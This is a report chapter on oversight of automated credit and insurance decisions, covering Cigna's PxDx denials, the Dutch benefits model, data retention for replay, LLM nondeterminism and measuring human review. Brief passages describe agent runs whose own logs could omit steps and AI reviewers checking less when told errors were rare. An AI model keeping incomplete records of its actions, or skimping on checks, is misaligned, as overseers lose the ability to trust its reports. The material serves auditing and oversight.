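Reporting on the American health insurer Cigna shows that a required signature may involve very little review. In March 2023, ProPublica described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", that let Cigna's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Company documents showed that doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

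At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, whereas even one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. Becker's reports in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* that a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits that followed rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to the California suit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label matters little for oversight, which depends on whether a doctor exercised any judgement over the claim.

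The plaintiffs in California allege that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director and that state law required one by a competent physician. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. The judge found that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over the use of PxDx, because Cigna's evidence showed that the system had not handled their claims. Cigna sends a separate letter after a PxDx denial, and its records contained no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence.

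Courthouse News noted that the judge did not decide whether Cigna's process was lawful. According to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026 and proposed to finish arguing by the end of March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

The patients had to rely on the insurer's records to establish how it had decided their claims. A lender's override record could help its customers in the same way, but only if it shows when reviewers accepted the model's output as well as when they overrode it. In the insurer's case, a log of overrides alone would omit 300,000 outputs that doctors had accepted.

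The Dutch tax administration used a risk model to select childcare-benefit applications for closer inspection. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 the authority fined the administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

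Officials checked the applications that the model ranked as riskiest. But Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials were not told why an application had scored high. They could look for mistakes in a family's paperwork, but could not see that nationality had helped raise the family's score. Honest review of each file could therefore make the bias worse, because officials found errors mostly among the people they inspected.

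The model was only one part of the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 also condemned the harsh application of the rules, under which families could be told to repay a whole year's benefits over small errors. Many families were harmed by fraud investigations that the model had not triggered.

One challenge during the scandal failed because the challenger lacked standing. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote a memo concluding that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her objection concerned the investigations of those parents rather than the risk model. She had the expertise and was willing to object, but her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

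### Who takes the blame

When a system like this fails, the person who approved the output is the easiest to identify. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose instruments gave them misleading information during the 1979 accident.

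Loan reviewers can easily be held responsible for bad decisions that other people contributed to. Suppose a reviewer has to check 100 files a day and approves a loan that the borrower could never have repaid. Her name is on the decision, but the file doesn't mention the people who set her workload, bought the model and turned down a request for more staff.

One remedy is to make a named executive accountable for the model. Under the OCC's framework, a bank's board and senior management may identify accountable executives and owners for each use of AI. This puts responsibility closer to the people who control budgets and can withdraw a model, in line with the view of the Bank of England and Financial Stability Board officials quoted earlier.

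The executive needs authority as well as a title. If she cannot hire reviewers or overrule the sales department, she is another crumple zone, blamed for failures she could not prevent. She could also blame the reviewer by pointing to the signature on the decision. Before disciplining a reviewer, the lender should therefore check the record for how much time the reviewer had, what evidence she could see and whether she had authority to disagree. A reviewer who ignored a payslip on her screen should answer for that, but if she had four minutes and no way to reach the applicant, the executive who set those conditions should answer instead.

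## Preserving development data so that results can be reproduced

To find out whether a reviewer or the model was at fault, an executive needs to see what the model did at the time, which depends on what the lender kept. "Reproducing a result" can refer to three aims, each of which requires different material.

| Aim | Question | What the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Did this model give this applicant this score? | The stored model and the inputs it received |
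| Rebuild | Does the recorded method produce this model? | The development data, code and settings |
| Independent replication | Would another team reach the same conclusion? | The raw data and a clear statement of the question |

In a replay, the lender runs the stored model on the stored inputs to reproduce the original output. In a rebuild, it retrains the model from the preserved data and code. In an independent replication, people who did not build the model use their own methods to test a conclusion, such as the claim that "months in current job" helps to predict default.

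Independent replication is the hardest to arrange, but it can catch errors that a replay or a rebuild would repeat. The lender's software turned blank answers about employment into zeros, and a replay or a rebuild with the same code would have produced the same zeros. A team that wrote its own code would have had to decide how to handle the blanks. But if the lender had saved only the zeros and not the original forms, nobody could have told a blank answer from a job that began last week.

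### What to keep

The Federal Reserve guidance calls for critical analysis of "the quality and extent of developmental evidence" but does not list what a bank should save or for how long. The lender might keep the following.

| Item | Why it matters | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data as they stood on the day | Later corrections change the records | Rebuild, replication |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Dropping "incomplete" files may have removed most seasonal workers | Rebuild, replication |
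| Labels and their definition | "Default" could mean one missed payment or three | Rebuild, replication |
| Transformations, the code that turns raw data into model inputs | This is where a blank became a zero | Replay, rebuild |
| Training and test splits | A model looks too good if someone tests it on loans it learned from | Rebuild |
| Code and software versions | A new version may round or sort differently | Replay, rebuild |
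| Random seeds, the starting numbers for random choices in training | A different seed can produce a different model | Rebuild |
| Every model version used | Without it, nobody can replay its decisions | Replay |
| Rejected versions, with reasons | They show what alternatives the lender had | Replication |
| Thresholds and their dates | The same score can mean approval in May and refusal in June | Replay |
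| Test results, including failures | They show what the lender knew at launch | Replication |
| Approvals | They show who accepted the model's weaknesses | Accountability |
| Live inputs and outputs | They show what the model received and returned for each applicant | Replay |

Development data is easy to lose by accident. Yorke ran 17 configurations of GPT-4o in April 2026 but lost the raw outputs when the cloud environment that stored them disappeared. Labels and scores survived for only eight configurations, so the published analysis covers only those.

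A lender's database changes every day, so a list of the tables used to train a model is not enough to reproduce it. Some borrowers who were up to date on their payments when the developers trained the model will have defaulted since. A **snapshot**, which is a copy of the data frozen at a stated moment, keeps such later events out of the data used to rebuild the model.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. One common kind has 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. If somebody changes one applicant's rent from €800 to €900, the fingerprint changes completely, so a validator can check millions of rows by comparing two short strings. A hash does not show what changed, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that nobody can explain a changed value without the content itself. The lender should store its hashes where the developers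 cannot edit them, since anyone who can replace both a file and its hash can hide a change.

A **lineage record** shows where a value came from and where it went. For "late payments in the past year", it might list the credit bureau's file, the date it arrived, the code that counted the payments and the models that used the count. Darapaneni and colleagues extend the record past the model's output to the decision, the action and its effect. If a bureau admits it sent wrong figures for three weeks, the lender can use these records to find every affected score and every row of training data that contains the error.

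### An applicant asks why, 14 months later

Suppose the lender declined a man's application 14 months ago and he now asks why. The model estimated his risk of default at 9.6 per cent. The lender has since replaced that model and raised its cut-off from 9 to 10 per cent. A validator replays the decision in six steps.

| Step | What she does | What happens if the item is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the decision | Looks up the date, model version and stored score | She has to guess which model scored him |
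| 2. Restore the inputs | Loads his application and the bureau's file as the lender received them | She has to use today's file, which may have changed |
| 3. Prepare them | Runs the old transformation code with the old software | Newer code may treat the same answers differently |
| 4. Score them | Runs the stored model and gets 9.6 per cent | A rebuilt model might score him at 8.8 per cent and approve him |
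| 5. Apply the rule | Compares 9.6 with the old cut-off of 9 | Against today's cut-off of 10, the refusal looks like a mistake |
| 6. Find the reason | Changes one input at a time and scores him again | She can confirm the refusal but not explain it |

She should go on to step 6 only if step 4 returns the stored score. If she got 9.1 per cent instead, some part of the system would differ from the original, and her explanation might be wrong for the model that declined him.

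Here the scores match. She finds that his existing debts raised his score most, and that the bureau's file lists two loans from the same company with the same start date and monthly payment of €150. The man confirms he had only one loan. When she removes the duplicate, his score falls to 7.8 per cent, which would have led to an approval.

The bureau corrected its file six months ago, so if the lender had kept only the score and requested a new file, the validator would have got 7.8 per cent and would not have known why the model declined the applicant. With the old file, she can offer him a new assessment and search for other applicants with duplicate loans. If a reviewer had looked at his application, the validator would also need the reviewer's notes, because a replay reproduces only the model's part of the decision.

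### A rebuild that disagrees about 300 people

Suppose the validator rebuilds the lender's current model and runs both versions on the same 10,000 applications. They agree on 97 per cent of decisions, so 300 applicants get a different decision.

The two models can still be equally accurate. The original makes 500 wrong decisions, so a rebuild that corrects 150 of them and makes 150 new mistakes also makes 500. This is usually called *predictive multiplicity*, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines as the ability of a prediction problem to admit competing models with almost equal performance but conflicting predictions.

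Small changes to the training data can change individual decisions because past data leave some cases uncertain. Suppose the training file contains six people much like a self-employed applicant, three of whom defaulted. Leaving out one of the six, or grouping them with slightly different borrowers, may move her across the cut-off. Across the whole file, such changes can cancel out, so the total number of errors stays the same but different people are affected.

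Comparable models could disagree by more than three per cent. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) describes a measure called discrepancy, the largest share of decisions on which any competing model differs from the best one. A single rebuild tests only one competitor. Two models with 500 errors each could disagree on up to 1,000 applicants if they had no errors in common. Yorke's eight configurations were similarly accurate but gave conflicting labels to 24.3 per cent of the questions, although disagreement is more likely with eight configurations and 21 possible labels than with two models and a yes-or-no decision. The two admissions models described earlier also disagreed about most applicants' ratings.

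If a rebuilt model's decisions differ from the original's, the validator should first suspect a problem in the records, because a conventional model rebuilt with the same data, code, software and seed should match the original exactly or very nearly. If the seed was lost, she can test whether that could explain the difference by training 20 more models that differ only in their seeds. Suppose the rebuilt model and the original disagree on about 3 per cent of decisions. If pairs of the new models typically disagree on about as many, the lost seed could be the cause. If they disagree on only 0.5 per cent, something else has probably changed, such as the data.

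She should also check who gained and who lost approval. Suppose the rebuild approves 6,000 people, as the original did, but group A gains 120 approvals and loses 60, while group B gains 30 and loses 90. The adverse impact ratio falls from 0.79 to 0.75, even though accuracy and the overall approval rate are unchanged.

For the 300 people themselves, the lender cannot assume that either model is right. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a "conflict ratio" to identify such people. The lender trains many models of similar accuracy and calculates, for each applicant,

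conflict ratio = smaller of (models that approve, models that decline) / all models.

If 120 of 200 models decline an applicant and 80 approve her, her ratio is 80 / 200 = 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. Another applicant with the same score from the lender's own model might have a ratio of 0.01 because 198 of the 200 models decline him. The lender has a much firmer basis for declining him than for declining her.

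The method works only if the models differ enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested it on artificial data in which half the cases were designed to be unpredictable. When they trained 10,000 models on the same sample, changing only settings and seeds, the models missed much of the conflict. Using 200 models, each trained on a different random selection from the sample, they came close to the true level of conflict except where it was highest.

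They also counted a model as comparable if its accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the best model's. Few lenders would accept a model that much worse, and there would probably be less conflict under a stricter limit.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that providers could use conflict ratios to meet the AI Act's requirement for information about accuracy for "specific persons". The provisions also mention groups, so a provider might reply that figures for each group are enough. Whatever the law requires, a high ratio is a good reason to give the file to a reviewer who can look for new facts. A low ratio does not show that a decision is right, because all the models may make the same mistake.

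### Questions that nobody asked at the time

With preserved data, a validator can check the developers' claims without relying on their summary. She can also apply a bias test that did not exist when the model was deployed, or one that nobody thought to run, such as a comparison of older women with everyone else.

The lender may also have to show whether it could have used a less discriminatory model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such an alternative exists in nearly all cases where a model has a disparate impact. The paper predates the federal rule change of 2026, but the question can still arise under state law. If a court asks in 2029 about a model from 2026, the fair comparison is with models the lender could have trained on the data it had in 2026, because a model trained on later data would have the benefit of hindsight.

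Retained data were decisive when New York investigated Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched with the bank Goldman Sachs in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others, including a co-founder of Apple, reported similar experiences.

The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for the Apple Card, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). It used regression, a statistical method, to compare women with men who had similar credit characteristics, and found that their outcomes were similar. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of unlawful disparate impact.

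The complaints alone could not have settled the matter, because couples who received similar limits had no reason to complain. The bank could also use its records to explain the decision for each person who complained to the regulator, citing factors such as income, debts and missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

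These records had not helped the customers when they first asked. A customer service agent could not explain the entrepreneur's result, and the bank made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal. The regulator criticised the lack of transparency, and the bank dropped the waiting period.

Outsiders cannot repeat the regulator's analysis. The published report does not list the characteristics the regulator controlled for, give the size of any remaining difference or explain how the regulator identified women. The choice of controls can determine whether a gap appears, as the earlier example of debts and postal districts showed.

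The New York State Department of Financial Services also warned that lenders build and test models on past data that can reflect earlier discrimination. Preserving the data does not remove that bias. If the lender in the example reran its model, each seasonal worker would get the same unfairly high score. The rerun would show where the score came from, but someone would still have to ask whether "months in current job" was a fair measure.

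### Why generative systems resist replay

A conventional scoring model normally returns the same score for the same inputs, but generative systems often do not. If the lender uses a language model to draft a decline letter and runs the model again on the same inputs 14 months later, the new letter may give different reasons.

One cause of variation in a language model's output is deliberate randomness. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the output should in theory be repeatable.

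Another cause is that vendors change their products. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a cloud provider may put a new version behind the same model name without announcing it. Yorke had this problem after repeating one configuration in September 2026, five months after the original experiment. The model's name was an alias that could point to different versions, so nobody can tell how much of the difference from the April results is due to a changed model.

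The least obvious cause is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains how this affects language models. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly alter the probabilities calculated for the lender's letter. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which one is more likely, and all the text after that point may differ.

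The company asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same. The rewritten calculations were slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvements.

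Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested repeatability on financial tasks by running each combination of model, task and settings 16 times. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, had a consistency rate of 12.5 per cent. With so few runs, its true rate could be anywhere from 3.5 to 36 per cent. They recommend small models for regulated work, but their test does not show that size is the problem, because they compared only five models and Thinking Machines made a model nearly twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B fully repeatable. Small models can also vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that the small Llama 3.1 8B varied in just under a tenth of cases at temperature zero, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4o mini.

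If repeating a run changes only the wording of an output, it may not matter to an applicant, but a changed decision would. When Yorke ran GPT-4o five times with nothing changed, any two runs disagreed on an average of 2.78 per cent of labels, and 5.42 per cent of questions changed label at least once. Doubtful cases are probably the hardest to reproduce. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical effects barely changed token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changed those between 0.2 and 0.8.

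Agents' results are even harder to reproduce, because an agent can reach the same decision in different ways. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases. On average, 94 to 95 per cent of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45 to 52 per cent followed the most common path, meaning the same tools in the same order with the same inputs and results. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 escalated a data problem all three times. In one run, its search for similar past problems found nothing, while in the other two, slightly different search terms found a record of 50 earlier cases. An overseer who saw only the decision to escalate would not know that the evidence differed between runs.

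Runs can also appear to agree when their records are incomplete. Khatchadourian deleted the same steps from the records of 48 agent runs, and the runs still appeared to agree perfectly. Comparing these records with a second set, made by the software that ran the tools, exposed every deletion. The lender should therefore have its payment system log what an agent did, rather than rely only on the agent's own log.

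The number of runs matters too. If a system gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another answer 10 per cent of the time, three runs will all agree with a probability of

0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73.

With eight runs, the probability falls to 0.43. A vendor who shows the lender three matching answers has therefore shown very little.

Saving the original output is the most dependable remedy, because it may not be possible to generate it again. For each letter, the lender should store the text it sent, the full prompt, the documents the model used, the settings and the model version. Khatchadourian and Franco also record version numbers for collections of source documents, because the documents may change even if the model does not. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes a "fingerprint" that OpenAI supplies with its answers to help customers notice changes to the system.

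*Belief-State Engine* (2026) fixes the model version where the vendor allows it and repeats the experiment on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep. A lender that stores such a model controls when it changes. Khatchadourian distinguishes rerunning an agent with live tools from rerunning it with the tool responses saved from the first run. Only saved responses prevent changes in outside data from affecting the result, and the test needs a rule for handling requests the agent didn't make the first time.

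The lender can also avoid part of the problem by letting a conventional model make the decision and using the language model only to put the conventional model's recorded reasons into words. A second draft may then be worded differently, but a reviewer can check both drafts against the same list of reasons.

### How long to keep it, and when to delete it

Storage is cheap. If each application and its bureau file take up one megabyte, 25 months of the lender's applications come to 250 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. It is harder to determine how long the lender is required to keep personal data and how long it is allowed to keep it.

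The AI Act's retention duties apply to credit and insurance uses from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the details of these duties in *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* and *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*. In the United States, Regulation B, as published by the CFPB, sets the retention periods for credit records.

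| Rule | What to keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality-management documents, and the declaration that the system complies | 10 years from the system's launch |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Logs that the system creates automatically | A period that suits its purpose, at least six months |
| Regulation B | Applications and the information used to evaluate them | 25 months after telling the applicant the result, or generally 12 months for business credit |

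Both AI Act duties apply to providers, including lenders that build their own models. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires, so they may have to keep them for longer than six months.

A lender could follow all these rules and still be unable to reproduce a decision. Article 18 covers documents about the system but does not list the training data. Regulation B covers the applicant's information but does not expressly mention the model or its code. After 14 months, an American lender should still have a consumer applicant's file but might already have lawfully deleted a business applicant's. Article 18's ten-year period starts when the system launches, so if a lender uses a model for nine years, the duty to keep its documents ends a year after the last decision.

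The GDPR, by contrast, lets organisations hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need them. It also gives people a right to have their data erased. An organisation can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs them for a legal claim, but a general wish to be able to rebuild the model is a much weaker reason. The OCC's framework mentions both retention and deletion without resolving the conflict between them. According to Morrison Foerster, banks may consider the retention and lineage of prompts, outputs and logs, as well as data minimisation and deletion.

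Early deletion can harm the people that privacy law protects. If the lender had erased the man's inputs after six months, he could never have learned that he was refused because of a duplicate loan. The lender should keep live inputs and outputs for at least as long as applicants can realistically complain or sue, and suspend deletion for anyone who has complained.

Code, thresholds, approvals and test totals contain little personal data, so the lender can keep them for the full ten years or longer. In the training data, it can replace names with codes, store the key separately and let only a few people access it. The GDPR still treats such data as personal, but a leak would do less harm.

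Removing names and addresses makes later bias tests harder, because American testers use both to estimate race. An American lender could make the estimates before removing this information and store them apart from the lending system. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* says a creditor may keep information it is forbidden to consider, but may use it to evaluate applications only where the rules permit. A European lender has less freedom, because Article 4a of the AI Act requires it to delete sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. It can keep the test's code and results, but may have to collect the data again for a new test.

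Erasure requests also affect rebuilds. Suppose the lender grants requests from 60 of the 50,000 borrowers in the training file to erase their data. Before deleting their rows, the validator rebuilds the model with and without them and finds that 12 of 10,000 decisions change. She records that number, the reason for the deletion and a new hash of the file. If a later rebuild differs from the original on about 12 decisions, the erased rows could explain the difference, but if it differs on 300, her successor will know to look for another cause.

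## Measuring whether the oversight works

The lender can replay its model to see what the model did 14 months ago, but it has no equivalent way to check its reviewers. To find out whether they catch errors, it has to test them while they work, as it would any other control.

Only one in five banks use tools to formally monitor how well human review of generative AI works, according to a 2026 Risk Benchmarking study reported in WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. They include four of the six global systemically important banks that answered, and two challenger banks. If no other banks do, about 30 answered this question, out of the 44 that Risk.net's *Model Risk* page says were in the study. A third of banks keep no logs for generative models, so they would struggle to work out later how many errors their reviewers missed.

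### What to measure

The lender needs five measures. The table uses the rates assumed earlier, which a real lender would have to discover by testing.

| Measure | Calculation | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong outputs corrected, as a share of wrong outputs reviewed | 141 of 235 (60%) |
| False reversal rate | Correct outputs reversed, as a share of correct outputs reviewed | 63 of 1,565 (4%) |
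| Agreement | Files on which two reviewers independently decide the same way | 90 of 100 |
| Time per case | Minutes from opening the file to deciding | 20 |
| Final quality | Wrong decisions left, compared with the model alone and the person alone | 422 with review, 500 for the model alone |

Agreement on 90 files in 100 sounds high, but two reviewers who each overrode 11 files at random would agree on about 80. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

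(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

Three experts who graded AI-assisted research in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) agreed with an average kappa of 0.67. High agreement does not mean that reviewers are right, because two people who accept everything the model recommends will agree perfectly without catching any of its errors.

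Time per case is just as easy to misread. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display that spelled out an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that checking less is the most common way to save time. He tested AI reviewers rather than people. When he told them that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, they checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when they had the true rate.

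To measure how well reviewers do on their own, the lender has to hide the model's output throughout some reviews. If reviewers do better without the output than with it, the model is making them worse. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to beat both only where people alone did better than the AI alone. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, did not show this average loss.

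### Why the override rate is not enough

The lender's reviewers override 204 of 1,800 outputs a month, or 11 per cent. They fix 141 errors and create 63, a net reduction of 78 wrong decisions. If they chose 204 outputs at random, the override rate would be the same, but they would fix about 27 errors and create about 177, a net increase of about 150.

The Chinese loan officers described earlier overrode the AI's refusal on most of the loans they approved. Chen and colleagues estimated the median effect of the officers' decisions at only 0.02 per cent of the amount lent, but the effects for the middle half of loans spanned more than 6 percentage points. A count of overrides would not show which of those loans the officers had improved.

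*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that if a machine is known to make errors, an override rate of zero means the operator is not reviewing its outputs.

### Planting errors in the queue

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to place seeded errors (cases with a known wrong output) among the ordinary files. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation of this kind by Biro and others, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a catch rate of about 25 to 35 per cent. The physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75 per cent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

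Such tests are still rare. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes using deliberately planted flaws to test AI developers' own review systems, and says nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers at those companies.

At the lender, 40 seeded errors a month would take up about 13 hours of reviewers' time, and somebody would have to write the files. Reviewers may also learn to recognise them, for example if every invented applicant has a tidy payslip. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a crime laboratory in Houston largely avoided this problem. The laboratory submitted 973 mock samples between 2015 and 2018, and analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that it helped to have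 case managers act as intermediaries between the people who request tests and the analysts. The lender could send its seeded files through the normal application route. Someone would also have to answer the applicant's telephone, or the test would penalise reviewers who try to find new facts.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. An omission from drafted text, unlike a false statement, leaves nothing on the page to notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) measured this in AI systems that check clinical notes. One common method could tell a faulty note from a correct version 89 per cent of the time when the fault was added or altered content, but only 57 per cent of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would score 50. People may differ, but a test using only false statements could badly overstate how well they review summaries. The lender can model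 its planted errors on real ones, such as the duplicate loan in the credit bureau's file, but not on kinds of error that nobody has found yet.

It is unethical for a lender that knows it has wrongly declined a real applicant to leave her file in the queue to test whether a reviewer notices. The lender should instead use invented applicants or disguised copies of old files, and its software should block any letter or payment that results. Reviewers should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which files are planted.

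### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the reviewers catch 24 of 40 seeded errors, or 60 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 45 to 74 per cent, so the lender cannot tell whether its reviewers miss a quarter of errors or more than half. To estimate a catch rate *p* within a margin *m*, it needs about

1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

seeded errors. For 60 per cent and a margin of five points, that is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 370. At 40 a month, the test would take over nine months.

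The figures for individual reviewers are much less certain. If the 40 errors are shared equally among five people and one of them catches five of her eight, her true rate could be from 31 to 86 per cent. The lender should not rank or discipline staff on that evidence. Giving the same eight files to all five reviewers would make comparisons fairer but would test fewer kinds of error.

A small insurer with one reviewer, who reads 360 files a month, would need more than 20 months to reach 370 seeded errors if they made up 5 per cent of her files. It can ask an easier question, which is whether she catches enough errors to make the review worthwhile. By the break-even rule given earlier, if a share *e* of outputs is wrong and she wrongly reverses a share *w* of correct ones, her catch rate has to be above

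w × (1 − e) / e.

If 15 per cent of the AI's outputs are wrong and the reviewer wrongly reverses 4 per cent of the correct ones, she needs to catch at least 23 per cent of the errors to avoid adding more errors than she removes. Catching 24 out of 40 is well above that threshold, even at the lower end of the confidence interval.

But the insurer must measure false reversals as carefully as catches. If the reviewer reversed 4 of 100 outputs known to be correct, her true false-reversal rate could be as high as 9.8 per cent, and she would have to catch 56 per cent of errors for the review to pass. The test could not settle whether she does. If she reversed 16 of 400, the upper limit would be 6.4 per cent and the required catch rate 36 per cent, so the review would pass. A small institution may therefore make better use of its time by adding files known to be correct than by adding more seeded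 errors.

### Reading the same file twice

In a blind second review, another person decides the same file without knowing what the first reader concluded. The Houston laboratory introduced this for firearms evidence in 2015, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015). The method uses real cases, so nobody has to invent errors. It takes the lender another 20 minutes a file, plus a third person's time to settle disagreements.

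Two blind readings can also help estimate how many errors both readers missed. Suppose each reader finds 18 confirmed errors in the same 200 borderline files, and 11 of these were found by both. The second reader has found 11 of the first reader's 18 errors, or 61 per cent. If she finds other errors at the same rate, her own 18 are 61 per cent of the total, which is therefore about 29. Together the readers found 25, so about four remain.

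That estimate is too low if both readers tend to miss the same things. If neither ever questions a credit bureau's file, they will make the same mistake on every duplicate loan.

### Leaving some cases unreviewed

Neither method measures what review achieves overall. To measure that, the lender could send a random half of its 1,500 borderline files to reviewers, let the model decide the rest, and compare the results. Because the split is random, the two groups should be alike in other respects.

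Lenders have run experiments of this type. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and algorithmic underwriting of car loans, using 140,000 randomly assigned applications, according to the working paper. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate, though people did about as well on simple, low-risk loans. This experiment compared people with a machine, rather than testing how well people check one. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) came closer to testing oversight by giving a random half of a group of lenders a slider to adjust a machine's credit score. According to Chen and colleagues, lenders with more discretion reduced their credit risk more.

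People can also improve on an algorithm's decisions outside lending. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) randomly gave child protection workers access to an algorithm in a trial with 4,681 observations. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. The workers did not simply follow the scores, and the researchers calculated that workers using the algorithm would outperform the algorithm alone.

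Random allocation is slow if the lender waits for repayments. Detecting a fall in defaults from 10 to 9 per cent would take about 13,500 loans in each group. If half of the borderline files led to loans, that would take three years. A panel could instead judge 500 files from each group without knowing which ones had been reviewed. This would take 333 hours, more than half of the reviewers' monthly capacity. It would have about a three in four chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 15 to 9.4 per cent. Applicants in the unreviewed half would lose a chance to have a wrong decision corrected, so the lender should exclude appeals and any legally required reviews from the random allocation.

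Comparing past decisions with later outcomes takes less work because the lender already holds the records, but declined applicants again have no outcome to compare. For drafted text, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording what kind of review each output received, which defects were found later, how serious they were and how long they took to find. Reviewed outputs may well show more defects than unreviewed ones, simply because managers send the hardest cases to people.

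### Why a good result goes stale

A reviewer who has used a model for a year may behave quite differently from one who has just started using it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with such changes. The paper separates several effects, illustrated here with invented results for the lender's twelfth month.

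| Reviewers in month 12 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never seen the model's output | 80% |
| See it for the first time | 85% |
| Have seen it all year | 82% |
| Saw it all year and now work without it | 76% |

The *immediate effect* of the output is a gain of 5 points. The *habituation effect*, which comes from repeated use, is a loss of 3 points, leaving a gain of 2. The *skilling effect*, which compares people who have lost access to the model with people who never had it, is a loss of 4 points. A lender that tested only new users would find only the 5-point gain.

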